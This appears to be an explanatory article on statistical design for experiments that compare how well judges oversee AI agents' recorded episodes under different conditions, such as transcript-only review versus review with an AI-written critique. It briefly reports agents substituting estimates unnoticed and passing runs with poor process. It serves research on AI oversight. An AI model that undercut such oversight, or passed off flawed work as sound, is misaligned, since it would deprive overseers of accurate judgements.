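# Paired within-episode designs for comparing AI oversight conditions

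## What does it mean to judge the same agent episode under two oversight conditions?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on its own over many steps, running commands, editing files or clicking through websites until it has a result to return. A person or another model then judges whether the work is acceptable. The judge may see only the final result or the full record of the agent's actions, perhaps with a list of suspected faults from a second AI system. An oversight experiment compares these arrangements and measures which leads to more correct decisions.

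An *episode* is the complete record of an agent's run on a task, including its actions and final output. Papers on agents mostly call it a trajectory or a trace. A *judge* assesses the episode and gives a verdict under an *oversight condition*, which is the information, help and procedure available for the assessment. The experimenter then scores the verdict against a *trusted answer*, a label for the episode that the judge does not see. In a *paired within-episode design*, judges assess every episode under each condition, and the experimenter calculates the difference in scores between conditions for each episode.

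In a typical case, a parent asks a web-browsing agent how much the family would save on aquarium visits by buying annual passes instead of day tickets, does other work while the agent runs, and returns to a dollar figure and a long log of clicks and screenshots. The parent must then judge whether the figure is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave this task to twelve people. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of those six users noticed. In two further studies, the researchers asked participants to imagine returning to a task the agent had already completed and to judge whether its answer was correct.

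The judge of a finished episode works from a complete record and cannot change what the agent does, unlike a live supervisor, who can take over the browser or refuse an action that needs approval.

### Conditions and trusted answers

The form of the experiment comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) varied the task, the judge and the oversight condition, or "protocol" in the paper's terms. In the simplest protocol, the judge answered a question unaided; in another, the judge first read a debate between two AI systems arguing for opposite answers. The study scored the judges against the labels of existing question sets. Those labels stood in for the experts used in sandwiching, an earlier scheme in which non-experts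 work with a model and try to match what experts can do.

Agent episodes give a judge more material to review, but the comparison works the same way. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives an independent review agent the record of how a coding agent produced its code, and measures whether the record helps the reviewer find defects. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) shows how much a condition can matter. In that study, model judges rated agents' solutions to data-formatting problems in neuroscience, with or without a human-made solution for comparison. Their ratings correlated with a human evaluator's at about 0.25 without the human-made solution and about 0.50 with it, compared with 0.607 between two human evaluators. Judges without the solution detected mistakes only slightly better than chance, while judges with it reached a balanced accuracy of 76% (the average of the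 share of flawed work they caught and the share of sound work they passed).

The trusted answer is the part most likely to cause problems. A test suite can supply it for code, but *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) points out that coding agents often work on tasks with no ready check of success. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* summarises work by Sahoo and colleagues, who found blind retries, missing verification or other poor process in 10.7% of the passing runs they examined. So the experimenter has to decide in advance whether "acceptable" covers the way the agent worked or only the outcome.

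One way around the problem is to create episodes that each have an expected label. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI judges on desktop work, had human annotators write pairs of instructions that differed in a requirement affecting success, then record themselves carrying out each one. A recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a candidate failure when paired with the other. The labels are then reviewed.

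The label, whatever its source, has to be set independently of the conditions under comparison. If the expert who set it had relied on the same AI critique that the judges read, agreement with the critique would be counted as accuracy. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students labeled the step at which an agent's run went wrong. They had AI summaries of the agent's activity, but the summaries contained no diagnosis, and each label had to rest on evidence in the original record.

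Some tasks have no known correct answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research tasks that call for judgement are likely to contain subtasks on which human experts disagree. Oversight experiments therefore use tasks with known answers, and it remains an assumption that a condition that works better on those tasks would also work better on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

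### The running example and the quantity to estimate

An experimenter might have 40 recorded runs of a coding agent judged under two conditions. Under condition A the judge reads only the transcript, and under condition B the judge also reads an AI-written critique. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking AI judges, separates the critique, which explains a judgement, from the judgement itself, which is only the verdict on whether the run contains an error. In this example the AI system writes one critique per run and the experimenter stores it, so that every judge under B reads the same text. Under both conditions the judge decides whether the agent's work is acceptable, and the experimenter marks the answer right or wrong.

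For a given run *e*, let *p*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) be the chance that a judge of the kind under study gives the right verdict from the transcript alone, and *p*<sub>B</sub>(*e*) the chance with the critique added. These are chances because judges differ from one another, and a model judge also differs from itself: in *Neurodata Without Boredom* the ratings from repeated runs of the same judge correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The experiment is meant to estimate

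Δ = the average of *p*<sub>B</sub>(*e*) − *p*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) over episodes of this kind.

Δ is the average difference in judge accuracy between B and A. The 40 runs are a sample for estimating it.

The average effect, Δ, can differ greatly from the effect in any single run. Suppose that in one run the agent left a bug, which 60% of judges catch under A and 90% under B, a gain of 30 percentage points. In another run the work is sound, but under B the critique raises a false alarm, and the share of judges who rightly accept the work falls from 90% to 70%, a loss of 20 points. Over these two runs, Δ is 5 points.

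Δ therefore depends on the mix of sound and faulty runs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each participant four questions, of which a language model had answered three correctly. All participants could question the model, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Final accuracy was 73% for those who read the arguments and 69% for the others, and the study found no evidence of an overall benefit. But the arguments were associated with better accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. If the model had been wrong on half the questions instead of a quarter, the same arguments might have appeared to help overall. An experimenter with 40 coding runs should at least state how many are faulty, and ideally report the difference between A and B separately for faulty and sound runs.

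### Why the episodes are few and unequal

A coding agent's run can contain hundreds of interactions with a code repository and outside tools, according to Hu and Chong. The desktop recordings in *AgentHorizon* have a median of 121 steps, and 83 of them have 200 or more. A fault may be obvious in the final output, or it may be one wrong assumption early on that everything afterwards depends on. Two runs of the same length can therefore take very different amounts of work to judge.

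Agreement among human annotators gives a rough measure of this. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a job, calibrated its AI judge against 100 runs labelled by five people. The annotators were unanimous on 68 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Among the 32 runs that divided them, it flagged eight that the majority had cleared. The judge would therefore appear much less accurate on a sample of contested runs than on a sample of clear ones.

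The figures from *LongRCA Bench* show a similar pattern. When two annotators each named the step at which a run went wrong, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. They were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of pairs, and only about one pair in nine fell between 6 and 20 steps apart. We would expect this split if some runs had an obvious cause of failure and others confused even competent readers, though uneven care among the annotators could produce some of the same pattern. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the erroneous steps in long runs and had to give evidence for each. Their agreement was 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Finding the faulty step is harder than deciding whether the work is acceptable, so agreement on plain verdicts may well be higher.

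Expert time limits the number of episodes. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) took 30 to 40 minutes on average to mark the errors in one agent's record, and rounds of checking brought the total to about 110 or 120 minutes. At 40 minutes a run, one judge would need nearly 27 hours to review the 40 runs under a single condition. At two hours a run, producing the trusted answers would take another 80 hours. A judge who only has to accept or reject should be faster than an annotator who classifies every error, but even at ten minutes each, 1,000 episodes would take one person about 167 hours per condition. Model judges can save much of this judging time, but any trusted answers that experts have to supply will still take just as long.

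### Four ways to assign episodes and judges

The 40 episodes are unequal, so if more of the obscure runs happened to fall under A, B would look better for reasons unrelated to the critique. Differences between judges could also skew the comparison, since some are more careful or know the programming language better. An experimenter can keep the episodes, the judges, both, or neither the same across conditions.

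| Layout | In the running example | Constant between A and B | Differs along with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes, separate judges | One group judges runs 1–20 under A, another judges runs 21–40 under B | Neither episodes nor judges | Episodes and judges |
| Same judges, different episodes | Every judge takes runs 1–20 under A and runs 21–40 under B | Judges | Episodes |
| Same episodes, different judges | One group judges all 40 runs under A, another judges all 40 under B | Episodes | Judges |
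| Same episodes, same judges | Every judge assesses all 40 runs under A and all 40 under B | Episodes and judges | Neither |

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe these layouts for psychology in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, where participants correspond to judges and "targets", such as faces or words, correspond to episodes. They treat both participants and targets as samples, so a finding about memory for word lists should hold for other words as well as other people. Likewise, a finding about critiques should hold for runs and judges outside the experiment.

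In a paired within-episode design, the same episodes are judged under both oversight conditions, A and B. The design uses *split-judge pairing* when different judges assess an episode under A and under B, and *same-judge pairing* when one judge does both. Radiology researchers have long used the second, fully paired layout. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes studies in which the same radiologists interpret images of the same patients and only the diagnostic test differs. With same-judge pairing, a judge may remember an episode when assessing it a second time, which is one form of what trial statisticians call carryover.

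Judd and colleagues also describe a counterbalanced design in which no judge reads the same run twice. Half of the judges would read runs 1–20 from the transcript alone and runs 21–40 with the critique, and the other half would do the reverse. Every run then gets verdicts under both conditions, and every judge works under both.

### The episode has to stay the same

Pairing by episode requires a recording that stays the same under every oversight condition. Medical studies cannot always pair by patient in the same way. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* notes that researchers have to use different patients for each test when the tests are mutually exclusive, for example because they are invasive or involve a high dose of radiation. A stored transcript, however, can be read by any number of judges under any number of conditions.

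Both judgments need to be about a single run of the agent, because a second run on the same task may take another route and fail in another place. Rerunning the agent would pair the tasks but not the episodes. The experimenter therefore needs to store everything the judge may consult: the transcript, the final output, the repository as the agent left it and, for condition B, the critique. Tasks on the open web need particular care because prices and opening hours change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to update some of the reference answers in the benchmark they took their tasks from. For their final comparison, they rebuilt the agent's interface without the live browser, the chat or any connection to a working agent, so that participants under both conditions reviewed fixed runs.

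With live supervision, the supervised and unsupervised runs are the same episode only until the first intervention. If a supervisor blocks a command at step 30, the agent does something else at step 31, and the two runs are different episodes from then on.

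## How much does pairing reduce the uncertainty?

Judging the same recorded episodes under both conditions removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. The gain in precision depends mostly on the correlation between judges' success on an episode under condition A and their success under condition B.

Another 40 runs would give a somewhat different estimate of Δ, the average gain in accuracy from A to B. The *variance* measures this spread as the estimate's average squared distance from the true value. Its square root, the *standard error*, is easier to read because it is in percentage points. In large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

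### The two variances

Suppose that every episode gets one verdict per condition, which the experimenter scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let σ<sub>A</sub>² be the variance of these scores from episode to episode under A, and σ<sub>B</sub>² the variance under B. If the conditions use separate episodes, *n* for each, the two averages vary independently, and the variance of their difference is the sum

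(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) / *n*.

If the conditions share the same *n* episodes, a sample with too many obscure runs pulls both averages down together, and the shared part drops out on subtraction. The variance becomes

(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>) / *n*,

where ρ is the correlation between an episode's two scores. It is 1 when judges get exactly the same episodes right under both conditions, and 0 when success under A is no guide to success under B.

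With equal variances, the variance of the estimated difference is 2σ²/*n* without pairing and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n* with it, so pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Judging 40 episodes under both conditions then gives the same precision as judging 80 separate episodes per condition, with 80 judgements instead of 160.

| ρ | Variance, relative to separate episodes | Standard error, relative to separate episodes | Separate episodes per condition that match 40 paired ones |
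|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 133 |

If ρ is negative, pairing increases the uncertainty. This could happen if the critique helped judges on the hard runs but confused them on the easy ones.

The table understates the benefit of pairing when recorded episodes are scarce. If an experimenter has only 40 episodes, using separate ones for each condition leaves 20 per condition. Judging all 40 under both conditions halves the variance even at ρ = 0, because each average then uses 40 verdicts. That doubles the judging but needs no new trusted answers, which may be more expensive than the judging.

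In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives both formulas for the closely related problem of comparing two language models on the same test questions, and recommends the paired version wherever practical. The worked example has an error. For a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 (before dividing by *n*), but the paper's own formula gives a cut of a half, to 1/12. Because of this error, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, when the correct figure is about 727.

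### Forty runs with right-or-wrong verdicts

Suppose the running example produced these counts:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong under A | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy is 60% from the transcript alone and 75% with the critique, so the estimate of Δ is 15 points. A right-or-wrong score with accuracy *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 under A and 0.1875 under B. If the 40 verdicts under B had come from 40 other runs, the standard error would be √(0.4275/40), or about 10.3 points. An analyst who overlooks the pairing would report the same figure.

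The paired analysis uses the difference between conditions on each run, which is +1 on eight runs, −1 on two and 0 on the other 30. These differences have a variance of 10/40 − 0.15² = 0.2275, so the standard error is √(0.2275/40), or about 7.5 points. The correlation ρ is 0.47. If the 40 recordings had been split between the conditions, with 20 separate runs in each, the standard error would have been 14.6 points.

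The 30 runs with the same result under both conditions carry no information about which condition is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other ten, the *discordant pairs*, which were judged correctly under one condition and wrongly under the other. If the critique made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour A or B. The chance of eight or more favouring B would then be 56/1,024, the same as the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of A gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, meaning that a useless critique would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine.

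That misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Pairing made the estimate much more precise, but the study is still too small for this result to be significant. A split of nine to one would have been significant, with *p* = 0.02. An experiment with five or fewer discordant pairs cannot reach significance, since even five out of five gives *p* = 0.06.

### Intervals for small experiments

A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is to take 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.2 to 29.8 points. This interval excludes zero, so the critique appears to help, contrary to the result of McNemar's test.

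The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Forty runs, of which ten are informative, are too few for that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against intervals based on the theorem for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated test results with known true values and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For one model's accuracy on 100 questions, the 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons with few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried did so much less often than their stated confidence level, including bootstrap intervals, which resample the data thousands of times. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two sets of scores.

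The normal interval fails most clearly when there are no discordant pairs. If judges got exactly the same runs right under A and B, every difference would be zero, and so would the standard error. The interval would then have zero width, which would imply certainty from just 40 runs.

A non-Bayesian remedy is the Bonett–Price interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for paired right-or-wrong data on 15 to 100 items. It adds one imaginary discordant run in each direction before the calculation. In the example, the interval is −1.3 to 29.9 points, which includes zero. For the test, the same paper recommends the "mid-*p*" version of McNemar's, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a *p*-value of 0.065. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact McNemar test below 25 discordant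 pairs and an approximation above.

The same ten runs therefore yield a *p*-value of 0.047, 0.065 or 0.11, depending on whether the analyst uses the normal shortcut, the mid-*p* test or the exact test. An experimenter should choose the method before seeing any verdicts. All three methods assume one verdict per run under each condition. If there are several, a mixed model is usually better.

### What pairing cannot remove

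With one independent verdict per condition, the variance of the run-by-run difference splits into three parts, where *p*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) and *p*<sub>B</sub>(*e*) are again the chances of a right verdict on run *e*:

Var[*p*<sub>B</sub>(*e*) − *p*<sub>A</sub>(*e*)] + average of *p*<sub>A</sub>(*e*)(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>(*e*)) + average of *p*<sub>B</sub>(*e*)(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>(*e*)).

Difficulty that is the same under both conditions cancels in the first part, leaving the variation in how much the critique helps from run to run. The other two parts are noise in the individual verdicts.

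Pairing does not remove verdict noise, because the two verdicts are separate draws. If 60% of judges would catch a bug, whether a particular judge catches it is a matter of chance, and that chance is independent between A and B. Differences between judges add to this noise, though using the same judge for both conditions can cancel some of them. The noise limits how large ρ can be. Miller considers questions whose chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Differences in difficulty then contribute a variance of 1/12, and noise contributes 1/6. With one verdict per condition, ρ could not exceed one third in such a sample, even if the critique changed nothing and every run were exactly as hard under B as under A.

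Averaging several verdicts per episode reduces the noise. In Miller's even-spread example, two answers per question cut the variance of a single average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared the sources of noise using millions of question-level results from pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Its standard error was about twice as large on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about six times as large between two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point.

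Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how pairing and averaging work together. For models that solve about half the problems, the difference needed for *p* < 0.05 is:

| | One answer per problem | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 12 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing reduces the noise from differences in episode difficulty, and averaging reduces the noise from luck. Both sources of noise are large, so doing only one may reduce the uncertainty less than an experimenter expects.

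Wang's results concern models answering questions, and judges of agent runs may be more or less noisy. The model judges in *Neurodata Without Boredom* did not fully agree with their own earlier ratings, so their ratings contain some noise that averaging can reduce. Human judges who differ in skill and attention are probably noisier.

Miller advises against lowering a model judge's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, until it always gives the same verdict. At temperature zero, the judge can go from being right 60% of the time on one run to always being right, and from 40% on another to always being wrong. In the evenly spread example, this removes the noise but triples the variance due to difficulty, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found about the same total noise at a temperature of 0.2 as at 0.8 on a test of code reasoning.

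Suppose noise makes up three quarters of the paired variance of 0.2275 in the 40 runs. Four independent verdicts per run and condition would reduce the standard error from 7.5 points to 5.0, and unlimited verdicts would reduce it to 3.8. For a fixed number of judgements, though, new episodes are always better than repeats, because they shrink every part of the variance, not only the noise. Repeats make sense once the experimenter has run out of episodes with trusted answers.

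The remaining 3.8 points arise because the critique helps more on some runs than on others. If half of the 40 runs contain a bug and half are sound, the earlier gain of 30 points on a run with a bug and loss of 20 on a sound one give the effect a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. This variation contributes about 4 points to the standard error of Δ, however many judges take part. The experimenter can remove this component by setting the numbers of buggy and sound runs in advance and calculating the difference within each group.

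### How large is ρ likely to be?

For language models answering test questions, the evidence suggests a moderate correlation. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular evaluations. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared McNemar's test with the unpaired formula on 40 pairs of models and found a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.53. Wang's rule of thumb is that when two models have similar accuracy *p*, the variance of the paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*). This is half the unpaired variance, so the rule implies ρ = 0.5.

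But Wang also notes that when models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests, their results look nearly independent. Someone who is guessing is equally likely to get any question right, so there is no shared difficulty for pairing to cancel. Pairing will therefore gain little if condition A leaves judges close to guessing, like the judges in *Neurodata Without Boredom* who had no human-made solution. This matters for oversight because a critique has the most room to help in those experiments.

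An older result from human debates is even less encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In a debate, two experts who had the story argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one expert argued for a single answer, which was right half the time. The experts were either people or GPT-4. When they were people, judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

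The researchers ran more than one session on some questions. If questions differed a lot in difficulty, verdicts on the same question would tend to agree, and the variance of judge correctness within a question would be lower than the variance overall. They reported these figures:

| Setting | Sessions | Overall variance | Variance within a story (sessions per story) | Variance within a question (sessions per question) |
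|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 155 | .13 | .15 (2.87) | .15 (1.45) |
| Human consultancy | 96 | .20 | .19 (1.88) | .21 (1.57) |
| AI debate | 87 | .17 | .23 (1.89) | .21 (1.16) |
| AI consultancy | 76 | .16 | .21 (1.58) | none (1.0) |

Only one of the seven within-group figures is below the overall variance for its setting (.19 against .20). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the choice of question explains none of the variance in whether judges were right. When verdicts are independent apart from the question they share, ρ cannot exceed √(*r*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of variance that the question explains under each condition. If either share is zero, ρ is zero too, and pairing would not reduce the uncertainty.

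The figures are based on very few repeat debates. At 1.45 sessions per question, the 155 human debates covered about 107 questions, so at most 48 questions had more than one debate. Two debates on a question give a variance of 0 if the judges were both right or both wrong, and 0.5 if they differed, so the average of these variances is unstable. Even if all 48 questions had exactly two debates, a rough 95% range for the within-question variance would be .09 to .21, so questions could explain anywhere from none of the variance to about a third of it.

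Each repeat was also a new debate with new arguments, so it corresponds to rerunning the agent on the same task rather than judging a stored transcript again. Two verdicts on the same transcript should agree more often, because the judges see the same evidence. The questions all came from a subset chosen for being hard, which narrows the differences between questions. Michael and colleagues used the table only to check that they could reasonably treat the debates as independent.

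None of these sources measured ρ for agent episodes under two oversight conditions. Until a pilot gives a better estimate, 0.3 is a safer planning value than 0.5.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

The experimenter can calculate ρ from the four counts of a small paired pilot. The numerator is the number of episodes right under both conditions times the number wrong under both, minus the product of the two discordant counts. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. In the example, ρ = (22 × 8 − 8 × 2) / √(24 × 16 × 30 × 10) = 0.47.

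Estimates of the correlation from small pilots are imprecise. A correlation of 0.47 from 40 episodes has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.7. With ten episodes, the interval would be about −0.2 to 0.85, which is too wide to be much use. These intervals use the usual approximation, which is rough for right-or-wrong data.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a similar problem with a different correlation, between test problems that share a source, such as a template or a code repository. Qiu used pilots to predict how much the spread of a score would grow when the problems came from fewer sources. The prediction errors ranged from −38% to +20% with pilots of six source questions, and from −12% to +16% with 15 to 24. Results from earlier systems on the same benchmark also worked well, without a new pilot. Similarly, the verdicts from one oversight comparison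 can serve as the pilot for the next if the episodes are similar.

Miller's sample-size formula uses the pilot's results to estimate how many episodes the experiment needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level requires about 7.85 × *v*/δ² episodes, where *v* is the variance of the paired difference for a single episode. With *v* = 0.2275 and a true gain of 15 points, the experiment needs 80 episodes, or a few more for the exact test. Using separate episodes for each condition would require about 150 per condition. The example's 40 runs give at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it is 21 points or more. If ρ were 0.2 instead of 0.47, detecting a 15-point gain would take about 120 episodes, and if it were 0.7, about 46.

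These numbers assume independent episodes. Qiu found that scores from 40 coding tasks drawn from two repositories had 1.25 times the spread of scores from 40 tasks drawn at random, making them only about as precise as scores from 26 random tasks. Pairing cancels differences in repository difficulty that are the same under both conditions. It does not help if the critique works better on one repository than on another. In that case, the experimenter should use Miller's paired standard error for grouped questions or draw the runs from more repositories.

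## Should one judge see an episode twice, or should different judges see it once each?

In a paired design, the two verdicts on an episode can come from the same judge or from two different judges. A judge who sees the episode twice may remember it, which can distort the second verdict. If two judges see it once each, their verdicts may differ because of the judges rather than the conditions. An experimenter can avoid most of both problems by using two judges per episode and having them swap conditions from one episode to the next.

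### What each kind of pairing cancels

A verdict depends partly on who gives it. Some judges read code better than others, and some are stricter. A judge may also do better on one episode than her general skill would predict, for example because she once maintained the library that the agent was editing. Statisticians call this a judge-by-episode interaction. If she judges that episode under both conditions, her skill, strictness and knowledge of the library affect both scores alike, so subtracting one score from the other removes their effects.

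However, a judge's first reading of an episode can affect her second. If she finds a bug from the transcript alone (condition A), she may remember it when she rereads the episode with the critique (condition B), whether or not the critique mentions it. Her result under B then partly reflects work she did under A. If she starts with the critique, she may remember its warnings when she judges from the transcript alone, and her result under A then partly reflects the critique. The size of the error depends on how long she remembers the episode.

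With split-judge pairing, no judge reads run 17 twice, but the difference between its two verdicts now includes the difference between two judges. Suppose judges' average accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between two judges picked at random then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, nearly as large as the 15-point effect in the running example. If one judge reads every run under A and another reads every run under B, this gap affects the comparison as much with 4,000 runs as with 40. Only adding judges reduces its effect, and the reduction is slow. With four judges under each condition, it still contributes about 7 points to the standard error.

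### The two-by-two block

The remedy needs only two judges and two episodes:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B |
| Judge 2 | B | A |

This is still split-judge pairing, since different judges assess each episode under A and B, but now both judges work under both conditions. Let *y*<sub>11A</sub> be judge 1's score on episode 1 under A, *y*<sub>12B</sub> judge 1's score on episode 2 under B, and so on. The comparison between conditions is

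(*y*<sub>11A</sub> − *y*<sub>12B</sub> − *y*<sub>21B</sub> + *y*<sub>22A</sub>) / 2.

This is the average score under A minus the average under B, so reversing its sign gives the estimate of Δ.

To see what cancels, treat each score as a sum of four parts: the average for the condition (*m*<sub>A</sub> or *m*<sub>B</sub>), the judge's departure from the average judge (*j*), the episode's departure from the average episode (*e*), and the quirk of that judge with that episode (*q*). Leaving out luck,

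*y*<sub>11A</sub> = *m*<sub>A</sub> + *j*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>11</sub>

*y*<sub>12B</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> + *j*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>12</sub>

*y*<sub>21B</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> + *j*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>21</sub>

*y*<sub>22A</sub> = *m*<sub>A</sub> + *j*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>22</sub>.

Each *j* and each *e* enters the comparison once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

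*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> + (*q*<sub>11</sub> − *q*<sub>12</sub> − *q*<sub>21</sub> + *q*<sub>22</sub>) / 2.

For example, let average accuracy be 60% under A and 75% under B. Judge 1 is 5 points better than average and judge 2 is 5 points worse. Episode 1 is 10 points easier than average and episode 2 is 10 points harder. Without quirks, the chances of a right verdict are:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
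|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 75% (A) | 70% (B) |
| Judge 2 | 80% (B) | 45% (A) |

B appears to help by only 5 points on episode 1, because the weaker judge had the critique, and by 25 points on episode 2, because the stronger judge had it. The average is 15 points, the true effect.

Now suppose judge 1 knows the library in episode 1 and has an 83% chance there instead of 75%. The estimate of Δ drops from 15 points to 11. If judge 1 had read episode 1 under both conditions and forgotten it in between, the extra 8 points would have appeared in both scores and cancelled out.

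Differences in strictness between judges cancel only if the two episodes are both faulty or both sound, because a strict judge is right more often on faulty episodes and wrong more often on sound ones. Suppose judge 1 is strict, gaining 10 points of accuracy on faulty episodes and losing 10 on sound ones, and judge 2 is lenient, with the opposite shifts. Judge 1 sees episode 1 under A and episode 2 under B, while judge 2 sees episode 2 under A and episode 1 under B. If episode 1 is faulty and episode 2 is sound, both scores under A rise by 10 points and both scores under B fall by 10, so the estimate of Δ (B minus A) is 20 points too low.

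The experimenter should therefore build each block from two faulty runs or two sound ones. In the counterbalanced design for 40 runs, the two halves of the group swap conditions after run 20, so runs 1–20 and runs 21–40 need the same number of faulty runs. The experimenter draws lots to decide which judges start with which assignment.

### What the layouts cost in precision

Suppose eight judges read all 40 runs once each, in the counterbalanced arrangement just described. With *m* judges and *n* runs, the variance of the estimate of Δ is

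τ²/*n* + ω²/*m* + 4(κ² + λ²)/(*nm*).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the critique's effect from run to run, and ω is the standard deviation of its effect from judge to judge. The quirks have standard deviation κ, and the luck of a single verdict has standard deviation λ.

Using a separate group of judges for each condition adds the term 4σ²/*m*, where σ is the standard deviation of the judges' average accuracy. With same-judge pairing, each judge could read 20 of the runs twice, for the same total of 320 verdicts. This removes κ² from the formula because the judges' quirks cancel, and the rest stays the same.

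The table below uses plausible values, in percentage points: 25 for τ (as in the earlier example of buggy and sound runs), 10 for ω, 15 for κ, 35 for λ, 10 for σ and 20 for differences in difficulty between runs. These values are illustrative, but together they fit accuracies of 60% and 75%.

| Layout (eight judges, 40 runs, 320 verdicts) | Standard error of Δ | Chance of detecting a 15-point gain |
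|---|---|---|
| One group judges all runs under A, another judges all under B | 9.8 points | 33% |
| All judges take runs 1–20 under A and runs 21–40 under B | 9.3 points | 37% |
| Counterbalanced: no judge reads a run twice | 6.8 points | 60% |
| Same-judge pairing, with no memory of the first reading | 6.6 points | 62% |

Counterbalancing, which swaps conditions between the two groups of judges, raises the chance of detecting the gain from 33% to 60% with the same number of verdicts. The difference grows with more runs. If eight judges were split into separate groups, the chance would stay just under one half even with unlimited runs, because the gap between the groups would remain, whereas counterbalancing would bring it to about 99%. These percentages use a normal approximation, which is somewhat optimistic with so few judges.

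Same-judge pairing gains very little beyond that, and a bias from memory of about 1.7 points would cancel its advantage in total error. The case for it is stronger if quirks are large, as they could be if the judges were specialists in different parts of the software. If κ were 30 points instead of 15, and luck correspondingly smaller, the standard error would be 5.9 points with same-judge pairing and 6.8 with the counterbalanced layout. Same-judge pairing is also the only way to pair by episode when only one qualified judge is available.

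### A debate trial that never repeated a story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used single exposure with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. As in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judges answered questions about stories they could not read, here with help from AI debaters or a single AI consultant. There were four conditions, because debate and consultancy were each tested with a fixed transcript and with a version in which the judge could question the models.

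In the main test, 21 judges each received 47 questions over four weeks, and the researchers collected 953 of the 987 possible judgements. Each judge worked under all four conditions about equally often, and each question received roughly five judgements under each condition. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. These accuracies are specific to 2024 models, but the balanced design makes it unlikely that easier questions or better judges explain the 10-point gap.

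Khan and colleagues never gave a human judge the same question twice, because people remember past experiments. They also never gave a judge two questions about the same story, since the first could reveal something useful for the second. Two coding-agent runs on the same task would raise the same problem, because a judge who has seen one agent fall into a trap will look for it in the next run, even though the transcript is new.

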